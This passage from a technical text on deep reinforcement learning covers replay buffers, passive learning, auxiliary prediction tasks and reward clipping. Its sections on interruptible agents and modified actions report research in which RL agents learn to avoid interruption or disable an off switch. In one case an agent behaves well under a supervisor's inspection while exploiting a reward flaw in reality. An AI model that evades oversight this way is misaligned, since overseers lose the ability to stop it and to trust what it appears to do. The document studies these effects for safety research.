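$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\kappa}}{\sum_k p_k^{\kappa}}$$

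The exponent κ sets the strength of the preference, and a κ of 0 restores equal probabilities. If a buffer holds four transitions with gaps of 4, 1, 1 and 1, and κ is 0.5, the program draws the first with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2.

Drawing some transitions more often distorts the averages that the network is supposed to learn. To compensate, the program multiplies each update by a weight:

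$$w_i \propto \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\nu}$$

Here N is the number of transitions in the buffer, and the program scales the weights so that the largest is 1. When ν is 1, the transition sampled twice as often gets half the weight, so its average influence is the same as under equal sampling. Perkins and colleagues started ν at 0.4 and raised it towards 1 during training. At 0.4 the correction is only partial, and the more frequently sampled transition has about 1.5 times the influence of each of the others.

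Under prioritised replay, unlike in DQN, the reward influences which transitions the program draws. An unexpectedly high or low reward widens the gap between the estimated value and its target, so the program draws that transition more often. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Perkins and colleagues compared the methods on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, using a very small network. Prioritised replay tended to learn in fewer episodes than uniform replay, but its final scores were sometimes lower, and it took about two minutes to run instead of 20 seconds. Results varied so much between runs that the comparison is weak evidence. In the Atari experiments of Fedus and colleagues, prioritisation had no significant effect on whether an agent benefited from a larger buffer, even though a larger buffer offers more transitions to choose from. Van Hasselt and colleagues,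 as described above, found that prioritisation made value estimates more likely to diverge.

### Training too much on early experience

A buffer that never discards anything gives early transitions more influence than later ones, even if the program samples all stored transitions with equal probability. If it draws B samples per step, it draws a transition recorded at step t about B × ln(T/t) times by step T. In a run of a million steps, it draws the thousandth transition, which comes from a nearly untrained agent, 6.9B times on average, and one from the halfway point only 0.7B times.

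Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues tested how much harm early data can do in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind the racing agent Sophy, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one version, the agent collected 100 transitions, trained on them 100,000 times, and then trained normally. It never recovered, even after collecting and training on almost a million new transitions.

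No one would choose to train an agent that way, but a high replay ratio can cause similar damage. At nine updates per step, the same algorithm performed poorly on this task. Nikishin and colleagues then gave the failing agent's buffer to a newly initialised copy of the agent, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. So the buffer contained useful data, but the original network had lost the ability to learn from it.

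As a remedy, they reinitialised some or all of the network at intervals while keeping the buffer. Performance collapsed at each reset, but on the simulated robots it typically recovered within a few thousand steps and often passed its previous level. With resets, the average over the middle half of soft actor-critic's results rose from 501 to 656 on a set of simulated control tasks. The same average rose from 569 to 762 for an algorithm that learns this kind of task from images. Emptying the buffer at intervals, however, seriously harmed performance.

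In one task, an agent had to swing up a pole for a reward that was rarely available. Without resets, it made no progress. About 2 per cent of its recorded attempts had reached the goal, so a lack of reward in the data cannot explain the failure. An otherwise identical agent learned a nearly optimal policy with resets, which occasionally reinitialised the last few layers of its networks. Explaining behaviour as optimal for the reward would have worked only for the agent with resets, because the other agent failed throughout its training.

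Resets also changed which replay ratio worked best. Soft actor-critic scored highest at 32 updates per step, where resets more than doubled its performance. In more recent work on Atari, Nagarajan and colleagues list a lower replay ratio among the changes that stabilised their double Q-learning agent. It updates both of its Q-functions once every eight steps, whereas Double DQN updates its single one every four. The tasks and amounts of play differ too much for a direct comparison, but it seems reasonable for a designer with little data to accept the risks of reusing it heavily. When play is plentiful, as it is for PQN with its many parallel games, even the buffer may be unnecessary.

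### Learning from another agent's data

Nikishin and colleagues gave a failing agent's buffer to a fresh network, which then gathered its own data as well. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) examined what happens to a network that never gathers its own data. Ostrovski and colleagues modelled their experiments on a 1963 study by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one controlled the movement. Only the active animal developed adequate vision.

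In the tandem experiment, two Double DQN agents start with different random weights. The active agent plays an Atari game and trains on batches from a buffer of its own experience. The passive agent trains on the same batches in the same order, but plays only during evaluation. Both have the same architecture, learning rule and rewards, yet the passive agent generally failed to learn to play well from the data that were enough for the active agent. Across 57 games, after 100 million steps, the two networks gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average.

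The active and passive agents' estimates tended to agree about the actions that the active agent usually took and to differ about the others. Suppose the best action in some state is worth 5 and another is worth 2, but a network estimates the second at 6. If this is the active network, the agent takes the overrated action, the low returns enter the buffer, and the estimate falls. If it is the passive network, the estimate may stay at 6, because the active agent doesn't share the error and rarely takes that action. The passive agent then takes the overrated action when it is given control.

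The deadly triad cannot fully explain why the passive network fails. Bootstrapping could contribute, since the passive network computes its targets from its own faulty estimates, so Ostrovski and colleagues tested its effect by giving the passive network the active network's targets instead. Both networks then trained on identical inputs and targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

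The forked version of the experiment also removes the difference in starting weights. Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent, copied it, and froze the original, which kept playing without learning. The copy began as a competent player and trained only on data from the frozen agent's play, yet its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The same happened when it learned on-policy values for the frozen agent, and even when it only learned to predict the returns the frozen agent had obtained. Although it predicted well for the usual actions, its errors on unusual ones were enough to ruin its play.

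Experiments that varied the data and the network support this account. Passive agents did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions, which put more alternatives into the buffer. They did worse when they trained for longer on each batch. In small control tasks, the gap between passive and active agents shrank with wider networks and grew with deeper ones. When the passive agent used the active network's lower layers and trained only the last layer, it performed as well as the active agent.

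The most direct remedy was to train the passive agent partly on its own play. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the training data came from that play, and disappeared at 50 per cent. An ordinary replay buffer includes such data automatically, because the agent keeps adding the consequences of its latest mistakes. A very large buffer can also help. Fedus and colleagues trained agents only on the complete record of another agent's training, 200 million frames per game. With multi-step returns, their agents typically outscored the one that had gathered the data. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that dataset size explains much of why their own results differed, though enlarging the passive agent's buffer in their experiments mostly postponed the decline.

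The tandem result complicates the claim that agents behave as they do because of their reward. The two agents trained on the same rewards for the same actions in the same states, yet they came to behave differently. An explanation of an agent's behaviour based on its training therefore has to include which agent generated the data.

### The cliff and the random step

Replay also restricts the choice of learning rule. An on-policy method requires the action the current policy would take next, but a buffer mostly contains actions taken by older policies, so designers who want replay use off-policy methods such as Q-learning. Changing the learning rule can change the learned behaviour even when the rewards stay the same.

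Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates the difference with a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right. The ten squares between the two corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route takes 13 steps, going up one square, along the cliff edge and down again. During training, the agent moves in a random direction, out of four, 10 per cent of the time.

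The on-policy method in this example is Sarsa, whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. Its update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning has the highest estimate in the next state, max Q(s′,a′), in that place. Suppose that γ is 1 and the next square lies on the edge, ten steps from the goal. Continuing to the right from there is worth −10. Going up or left is worth −12, because it adds two steps, and stepping down is worth −113, for the fall and the 13 steps from the start.

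Q-learning's target is −1 − 10 = −11. Sarsa's varies with the next action, but on average it is

$$-1 + 0.925 \times (-10) + 0.05 \times (-12) + 0.025 \times (-113) \approx -13.7$$

The edge square is therefore worth about 2.7 points less under Sarsa, and bootstrapping adds up such differences along the edge. Sarsa learns a path further from the cliff, while Q-learning learns to walk along the edge.

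The agent has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping down at random at each edge square, so its chance of falling along ten squares is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. This lowers the average score by about 22 points per crossing. A path one row higher takes two more steps, but the agent falls only if it makes two random downward moves in succession, which happens in well under 1 per cent of crossings. The Sarsa agent collects more reward during training. If the designer then switches off the random actions, the Q-learning agent does better, because it takes the shortest route and never falls.

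Both agents can be described as maximising the same reward. To explain an agent's behaviour as optimal, we have to specify whether its random actions count as part of that behaviour, and Q-learning's update rule leaves them out. If the random actions are gradually phased out while the agent still tries every action often enough, both methods converge to the shortest path and the difference disappears.

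A replay buffer makes an agent more likely to learn to walk along the cliff edge, but it doesn't guarantee this. Nagarajan and colleagues describe Q-learning as a special case of a method whose target averages the values of the next actions under any chosen policy. If that policy includes the 10 per cent of random moves, an agent can learn from a buffer and still keep away from the cliff.

### Interrupted agents

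The same difference in update rules matters when a person sometimes overrides an agent. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, which gives the robot a reward of 0. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out. A more capable agent might learn to disable the button that stops it.

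Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if the policy it learns comes to perform as well as one that is optimal when no further interruptions occur. In one of their examples, an option is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 when interruptions occur at least half the time. Another option never leads to an interruption and is worth 1.8. A safely interruptible agent should still learn to choose the first option.

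When the supervisor forces an action, a Q-learning agent records the action and its result, which is accurate information about that action. The forced action doesn't affect the value of the state before it, because Q-learning's target for that state uses the best available action. Sarsa's target uses the action that follows, forced or not, so interruptions lower the value of everything that tends to lead to them. In the example, Sarsa learns to take the option worth 1.8. Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, replaces the forced action in the target with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

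The proofs assume a table of values, a finite environment in which every state can be reached from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Constant interruptions could keep the agent from trying every action often enough, so the probability of interruption has to start below 1 and rise slowly. The proofs don't cover neural networks. Interruptions change what the buffer contains, and the tandem experiments suggest that a network's estimates can go badly wrong for actions that the data rarely include. These errors might make a deep Q-learning agent respond to interruptions after all.

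### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any case where the action taken may differ from the one the policy selects. Besides interruptions, this covers faulty motors, safety filters and exploration noise. The cliff is an example, because the policy selects the step to the right and a random process sometimes replaces it.

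Langlois and Everitt show that whether a method is on-policy or off-policy does not determine whether it ignores such modifications. Earlier experiments by Jan Leike and colleagues had suggested that off-policy methods ignore them and on-policy methods adapt to them. Langlois and Everitt compared Q-learning with two on-policy versions of Sarsa and with an evolution strategy, which tries variations on a whole policy and moves towards those with higher total reward. Virtual Sarsa, like Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy, while empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment executed. Although virtual Sarsa is on-policy, it ignores modifications, as Q-learning does.

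The main test environment has a flawed reward. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10 per cent of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task as intended earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules.

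| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

For each algorithm, all 100 training runs produced the same policy. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned the policy that would be best without a supervisor, and the supervisor stopped them nearly every time. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications to later actions but not to the current one, so it avoided reality but still tried to exploit the flaw when it ended up there. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well under inspection and exploit the flaw in reality. Working honestly throughout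 would have earned an average reward of 1.8.

Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the preferable agents here, despite their low rewards, because their attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. They also point out that these algorithms are counterexamples to the assumption that reinforcement learning always leads to reward-maximising behaviour. Both depart from it systematically, because they converge to the best policy for an environment without the modification.

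None of this requires the agent to know about the supervisor. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model as a causal graph, which shows that the agent's decisions depend on the state and not on the modification. The evolution strategy compares policies only by their total reward, so it can arrive at a policy that looks deceptive without any representation of being watched.

Ignoring modifications is sometimes undesirable. Langlois and Everitt also adapted two small grid tasks from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then become random, and it has trouble reaching its goal. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

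A designer can get the desired behaviour in both tasks by choosing what to record. If the program stores the action that took place, Q-learning ignores the modification. In the whisky task, the program could instead store the action the policy selected. The random stumbling would then appear in the data as part of the environment's behaviour, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. This works only when the modification depends on what the policy would do in the current state, so it would not help with a supervisor who checks the policy's behaviour in a simulation.

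## Do auxiliary prediction tasks change behaviour or only the speed of learning?

An auxiliary prediction task can affect how a trained agent behaves as well as how it learns, because the task helps form the features the agent uses to choose actions. The agent still uses these features when it plays without the task's output.

Training minimises a combined loss, which *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives in its usual form:

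$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \mu\, L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here L_RL is the loss of the main learning rule, L_aux is the error on the extra prediction, and μ is the weight on that error. The main output receives only the gradient of L_RL, and the extra output only that of L_aux. The shared layers, with weights φ, receive both:

$$\Delta\phi \propto -\big(\nabla_\phi L_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,\nabla_\phi L_{\text{aux}}\big)$$

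If the main loss pushes a shared weight down by 0.2, the auxiliary loss pushes it up by 0.3, and the auxiliary loss is multiplied by μ = 0.5, the weight falls by 0.05. The auxiliary task directly affects the policy only through such changes to shared weights. It also affects the policy indirectly, because an agent whose policy has changed gathers different data to learn from.

### What the extra outputs learn

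In reconstruction, the extra output has to reproduce the screen from the network's features. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes contrastive learning as training that makes the features of matching samples more similar and those of non-matching samples less similar. Two different crops of the same screen might count as a match.

A third kind of task, self-prediction, predicts the network's own features one step later. If h_t stands for the features at step t and f is a small extra network, the version in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) is

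$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lVert f(h_t) - h_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

A network could bring this loss to zero by giving every state the same features, but those features would be useless for choosing actions. Many systems compute h_{t+1} with a delayed copy of the network, which helps prevent this.

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) made auxiliary tasks prominent in deep reinforcement learning. It introduced UNREAL, an agent built on an on-policy actor-critic method. In one of the agent's auxiliary tasks, reward prediction, an extra output used three successive frames to predict whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Half of the training examples for this task came before a nonzero reward, however rare such rewards were in the game. This skewed sampling would have distorted a value estimate, but the extra output was used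 only to shape the agent's features.

In another task, pixel control, the program divided the middle of the screen into a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Each cell had a pseudo-reward, equal to the average change in its pixels since the last frame, and its own Q-function for maximising that change. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote the overall objective as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] + \lambda \sum_c \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\big[R^{(c)}\big]$$

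where R is the return from the game, R^(c) the return from cell c's pseudo-reward, and λ a weight. The formula may look as though it pays the agent for changing pixels. But each pseudo-reward counts only under its own policy π_c, which never controls the agent, and the acting policy π appears only in the first term. Some of the walls in the test environment shimmered. An agent with pixel change added to its own reward, as a curiosity bonus might do, would gain by standing in front of one, whereas UNREAL's acting policy would gain nothing.

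Auxiliary tasks might still affect behaviour indirectly. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that weighting pixel control too heavily could bias the features towards whatever changes pixels most, and so draw the agent to highly random states. No experiment supports this conjecture.

### What UNREAL achieved

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game. The original agent, which had no auxiliary tasks, averaged 54 per cent of an expert human's score, while UNREAL averaged 87 per cent. The median rose from 45 to 92 per cent. UNREAL also needed about a tenth as many steps to reach the original agent's best score. These figures come from the three best runs in a search over training settings. On one level, the original agent never learned. Reward prediction, pixel control and extra value training on replayed experience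 each helped, and using all three helped most.

UNREAL's higher scores could simply mean that it had learned more by the time training stopped. Faster learning is harder to reconcile with the results of a smaller comparison on three maze levels. There, learning to control pixel changes worked better than predicting them, and predicting them worked better than reconstructing the screen. Reconstruction sped up learning at first but led to lower final scores than using no auxiliary task. Jaderberg and colleagues suspected that it made the network focus on irrelevant parts of the image, since the objects that carried reward were rarely in view.

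### A network with one hidden unit

The simplest network in which this can happen has one hidden unit and two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Predicting the return requires x₁, and the auxiliary task is to predict x₂. Both outputs use the hidden unit h = ax₁ + bx₂. Each output can rescale h, so we can fix a² + b² = 1.

The best prediction of x₁ from h is then ah, with an average squared error of 1 − a², which equals b². Likewise, the best prediction of x₂ has an error of a². The combined loss is

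$$b^2 + \mu a^2 = \mu + (1-\mu)\,b^2$$

If μ is below 1, this is lowest when b = 0, so the unit carries only x₁ and the auxiliary task has no effect on it. If μ is above 1, it is lowest when b² = 1, so the unit carries only x₂. An agent that should turn left or right depending on x₁ would then have to guess, although its reward function has not changed.

Below the threshold, the auxiliary task only slows learning. If both outputs adapt at once, the pull on the unit towards x₁ is proportional to 1 − μ, where μ is the auxiliary weight, so at μ = 0.9 the pull is a tenth as strong as with no auxiliary task. If the auxiliary target were also x₁, the pull would be proportional to 1 + μ and learning would be faster. In both cases the unit ends up carrying x₁.

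The threshold is 1 only because the two targets have equal variance. If the return had a standard deviation of 0.1, its squared errors would be a hundred times smaller and the threshold would fall to 0.01. A weight that is harmless in one environment can therefore do serious harm in another. Jaderberg and colleagues tried pixel-control weights from 0.01 to 0.1 in Labyrinth but from 0.0001 to 0.01 on Atari, where the amount of pixel change differs from game to game.

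With two hidden units the conflict disappears, because one unit can represent x₁ and the other x₂, making both errors 0 whatever the weight. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) prove a general version for linear regression in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, an optimal solution gives each task the same predictor it would have learned alone. The tasks then don't help each other either, which is a disadvantage when one of them has little data. With fewer units, they can help or interfere, depending on how similar the tasks and their data are.

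*Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) describes what a layer with too few units retains in an idealised case. The auxiliary targets form a table with a row for each state and a column for each target. A layer of d features trained on this table keeps its d strongest patterns (the top singular vectors), whether or not they matter for reward. In their Atari experiments, the researchers learned features from auxiliary tasks alone and then fitted a simple value function on top. The smallest networks did best with 10 or fewer tasks and the largest with 50 to 100, so larger networks could make use of more tasks.

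### When auxiliary tasks help and when they hurt

Real networks have hundreds of features, but a screen has thousands of pixels, so irrelevant detail can still take up capacity needed for what matters. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) tested this by adding between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots, which left the best achievable return unchanged. As more numbers were added, agents that predicted their next observation got worse much faster than agents that predicted their own future features. No network can predict fresh noise, so the errors on those numbers presumably kept disturbing the shared layers throughout training.

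*Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) found that with visual distractors, reconstruction could make training diverge so badly that the agent learned nothing. Reconstructing only the task-relevant parts of the image was enough for good performance when rewards were rare, but this requires knowing which parts are relevant.

An auxiliary task can also be more useful when a network has little capacity, if the task requires the same information as earning the reward. In a simulated foraging task, *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023) found that agents with large enough networks learned with or without an auxiliary task. Predicting the next state let an agent succeed with a narrower layer. This advantage disappeared as the environment's transitions became more random, which left less for the auxiliary task to predict.

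More recent systems often combine several tasks. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, trained simulated robots from images with three: self-prediction over five steps, prediction of the next observation, and prediction of the rewards over the next few steps. They blocked the policy's own gradient from reaching the shared layers, so only the value loss and the auxiliary losses shaped the features on which the policy relied. They then removed or altered one component at a time and averaged over 28 tasks:

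| Version | Mean score out of 1,000 | Mean score relative to an older method |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 626 | 5.05 |
| No next-observation prediction | 615 | 4.29 |
| No short-term reward prediction | 613 | 4.60 |
| No self-prediction | 608 | 2.62 |
| Self-prediction applied directly to the shared features | 597 | 3.73 |

The complete system placed two small linear layers, called adapters, between the shared features and the self-prediction task. By raw score, using the task without adapters was worse than leaving the task out. The relative scores reverse that order, but they give great weight to tasks on which the older method scored very low. In humanoid-walk, for instance, 15 points out of 1,000 count as a large improvement on 2. It seems safe to conclude that self-prediction helped with the adapters in place, but it is less clear that it did harm without them.

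The ablation runs also ended early, at 500,000 steps. The complete system's score on humanoid-walk was only 15 at that point and rose to 316 by 2 million steps, so the ablations cannot distinguish faster learning from a better final policy.

The benefits vary a lot between tasks. In *NASDAQ* (2026), a reconstruction task raised the score of a simulated one-legged robot from 1,700 to 2,856, but barely changed the score of another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, which went from 16,597 to 16,742. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* reports that self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and detrimental in others, and suggests that it helps a network retain information when the reward is uninformative. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, auxiliary prediction tasks help most when the target matters for success and the agent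 cannot determine it from the current observation. Predicting the target forces the network to retain past information or infer what is hidden.

The most drastic harm in recent work occurred in preliminary experiments for *Wiring Matters* (2026), where a robot policy that follows instructions also learned to predict affordances, the ways in which a robot can handle an object. When the gradient from this auxiliary task reached the main network, the robot's ability to follow instructions collapsed. *Wiring Matters* avoided the problem with a stop-gradient, which lets an extra output read the shared features without changing them. Because the task could then no longer influence the policy through its gradient, the paper's design fed the prediction's features back into the policy as an input. The policy then used those features to choose actions, so deleting the prediction output after training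 would no longer be harmless.

### Learning before any reward arrives

Interference explains how an auxiliary task can do harm, but not why one should help most when reward is rare. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) offers an explanation. It models the value of a state as its features multiplied by output weights, so each update changes the features in proportion to those weights. If the agent has found no reward, the correct value of every state is 0, and the network can output this by shrinking the output weights almost to 0. The features then almost stop changing, and the network learns little more about its environment.

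Adding outputs that all predict the same return does not solve the problem. Lyle and Rowland analyse a network with a very large number of such outputs, each with fixed random weights. With no reward, each feature, written as a list f of its values in every state, changes over training time according to

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\,f$$

where P is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the current policy, and I is the identity matrix.

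Suppose there are two rooms, the agent stays in its current room with probability 0.9 at each step, and γ is 0.9. A feature starts at 3 in the first room and 1 in the second, so it has a shared part of 2, plus or minus a difference of 1. The shared part decays at a rate of 1 − γ = 0.1. The difference decays at a rate of 1 − 0.8γ = 0.28, where 0.8 is the probability of staying minus the probability of moving. After 10 units of time, the feature is about 0.80 in the first room and 0.67 in the second. After 50, it is about 0.013 in both, and the network can barely distinguish the rooms. Lyle and Rowland call this representation collapse.

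For a while, the shrinking features do carry information, because the patterns that fade last are those that change slowly as the agent moves around. The network therefore picks up something about the layout of its environment without any reward. To keep the features from vanishing, Lyle and Rowland gave each extra output a random made-up reward and trained it to predict the resulting return. This adds a constant term z to the equation, and the feature settles at

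$$f = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} z$$

If the made-up rewards contribute 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, the feature settles at about 6.8 in the first and 3.2 in the second, so the rooms remain distinct.

The researchers tested this with a Double DQN agent on five Atari games and on a version of Pong that hid negative rewards. The random-reward task generally did well where rewards were sparse, especially in Montezuma's Revenge. To the researchers' surprise, it also helped in games with frequent rewards, though training was unstable in Seaquest.

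The mathematics describes a simpler system than the one tested. In a small grid world where the output weights trained along with the features, the features did not develop as predicted. Farebrother and colleagues also point out that the Atari agents did best with a single auxiliary task, although the theory assumes very many. The account of collapse explains why some extra signal helps, but not how many tasks to use.

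### Faster learning or a different outcome

In *Work in Progress*, Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020) write that an auxiliary task might help a network learn the same features sooner, or learn different and possibly better ones. They trained an actor-critic agent in VizDoom, a first-person 3D environment, with an extra output that predicted each pixel's discounted future values.

Without the auxiliary task, the agent learned from sequences of 128 steps but failed with sequences of 8, even when more parallel games made up for the smaller amount of data per update. With the task, 8 steps were enough to match the original performance and sometimes exceed it. Setting the weight on the auxiliary loss too low or too high reduced performance.

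With sequences of 32 steps and no auxiliary task, six of ten runs levelled off early and generally did not recover, while the other four kept improving. The average scores did not show this split. If the auxiliary task works by preventing runs from levelling off early, it does more than speed up learning, because further training without it would not have produced the same policy.

An auxiliary task should affect only the speed of learning when the shared layers have enough capacity for both tasks and the main loss alone would eventually produce the same policy. The gain in speed can still be large. In his course *CMPUT 628 Deep RL*, Machado explains that auxiliary tasks supply denser gradients, mainly early in training. He also presents an argument that features specialised for the final value function may be poorly suited to the many value functions an agent has to represent before reaching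 it.

A further condition for an auxiliary task to change only the speed of learning is that the training environment has only one optimal policy. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors, and the rewarding door is always both green and on the left. Elsewhere, colour and position vary independently, but nothing the agent does there affects its return. A network with one hidden unit can choose the rewarding door by colour or by position. The main loss favours neither, so an auxiliary task that predicts the colour of objects everywhere will make the network use colour, however small the task's weight. A task that predicts position will make it use position instead. The two agents receive equal reward in training, but they go through different doors if someone moves the green door to the right. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong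 goal in a new setting.

There is some evidence that networks can perform a task equally well while learning different features. In the foraging experiments, a network without auxiliary tasks tended to devote more of its representation to the area around rewarding states, while one that predicted the next state captured the overall layout better. Both learned the task if they were large enough.

A more direct test uses new environments. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) trained MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, on 500 levels of each of 16 games and then tested it on levels it had never seen. Adding a contrastive task improved its scores on the new levels. We would expect this if the auxiliary task favoured features that remain useful across levels. But an agent that has learned the training levels better will often do better on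 new ones too, so the higher scores may partly reflect faster learning.

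## Which additions change the objective itself?

Reward clipping, bonuses and penalties change the quantity that training maximises, unlike auxiliary prediction tasks. Some of these changes provably leave the best policy the same, while others reverse the agent's preferences.

### Clipped rewards

DQN's clipping turns every positive reward into 1. Suppose one route through a game collects a single reward of 100 and another collects three rewards of 10. Ignoring discounting, the first route earns more in the game's own score, 100 to 30, but less after clipping, 1 to 3. The best policy under clipped rewards takes the lower-scoring route, so further training would not correct this. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping could affect their agent's performance.

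Dividing every reward by 100 would have kept the order, with values of 1 and 0.3. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, but choosing that number is difficult because the scale varies widely between games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) tracked the average size of the value targets during training on unclipped Atari games. The average passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never exceeded 15 in Bowling.

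The scale of the rewards affects how a neural network learns, even though it doesn't change the best policy. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that doubling the targets doubles both the errors and the weights of the last layer, so the updates to the lower layers quadruple. When they trained Double DQN without clipping, its typical gradient size varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could suit every game.

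Reward scale alone can decide whether an agent succeeds. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained an actor-critic method on Catch, a simple game, with rewards multiplied by different constants. The agent scored 0.993 with ordinary rewards, but only 0.002, about the same as random play, with rewards a thousand times larger. The best policy was the same in both cases, so an explanation based on optimality would not account for this failure either.

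Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt as an alternative to clipping. PopArt keeps a running mean and spread of the targets and trains the network on normalised targets. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the last layer so that the value estimates stay the same. If the last layer outputs 3, with a spread of 2 and a mean of 4, the estimate is 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. If the spread then becomes 5 and the mean 0, PopArt rescales the layer to output 2, and the estimate is still 10. The agent therefore ranks actions by the original rewards. On Catch with the enlarged rewards, PopArt restored the score to 0.996, but it did not help when the rewards were a thousand times smaller than usual.

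Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Double DQN trained on clipped rewards with Double DQN trained on unclipped rewards using PopArt, across 57 Atari games. The PopArt version did at least as well on 32 games, and the median difference was only 0.4 per cent, but there were large differences in individual games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, but clipping gives it the same reward as a pellet. The PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

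In Time Pilot, training on the true rewards instead of clipped ones lowered the score. The PopArt agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that discounting is partly responsible. With a γ of 0.99 and about 15 decisions a second, a reward 12 seconds away has 16 per cent of its full weight. The PopArt agent was therefore optimising the true rewards over a short horizon, and clipping happened to offset some of the resulting error.

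Clipping may work well on Atari for a similar reason. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that collecting many rewards, regardless of their size, suits the design of many of these games. There is no reason to expect this to hold in other environments, where one rare event may matter more than many common ones.

### Lost lives and distant rewards

DQN also changed the task by ending the training episode whenever the agent lost a life, so the learning target at that point leaves out any later reward. Suppose an agent can collect a bonus of 10 by sacrificing one of several lives, and the play that follows is worth 50 whether or not it does so. Under the game's rules, the sacrifice brings the total to 60 instead of 50, but if losing a life ends the episode, the agent gets only 10. An agent trained this way should be more cautious than is best for its score, although a designer may welcome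 that caution while the agent is still learning to survive.

The end of an episode can carry a lot of information about how to play. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) notes that an artificial reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough for a high score in some games, including Breakout. If every step has a negative reward instead, the agent will try to die as soon as possible.

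Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that letting returns continue past "game over" is risky, because an agent could collect a reward near the start, deliberately lose, and repeat this forever. The designer's choice of where an episode ends therefore affects which policy is best.

The discount factor also affects which policy is best, as in the corridor, where a low γ favoured the single coin. Designers usually choose a low γ to keep value estimates smaller and less dependent on the distant future, which is harder to predict, rather than because they prefer early rewards.

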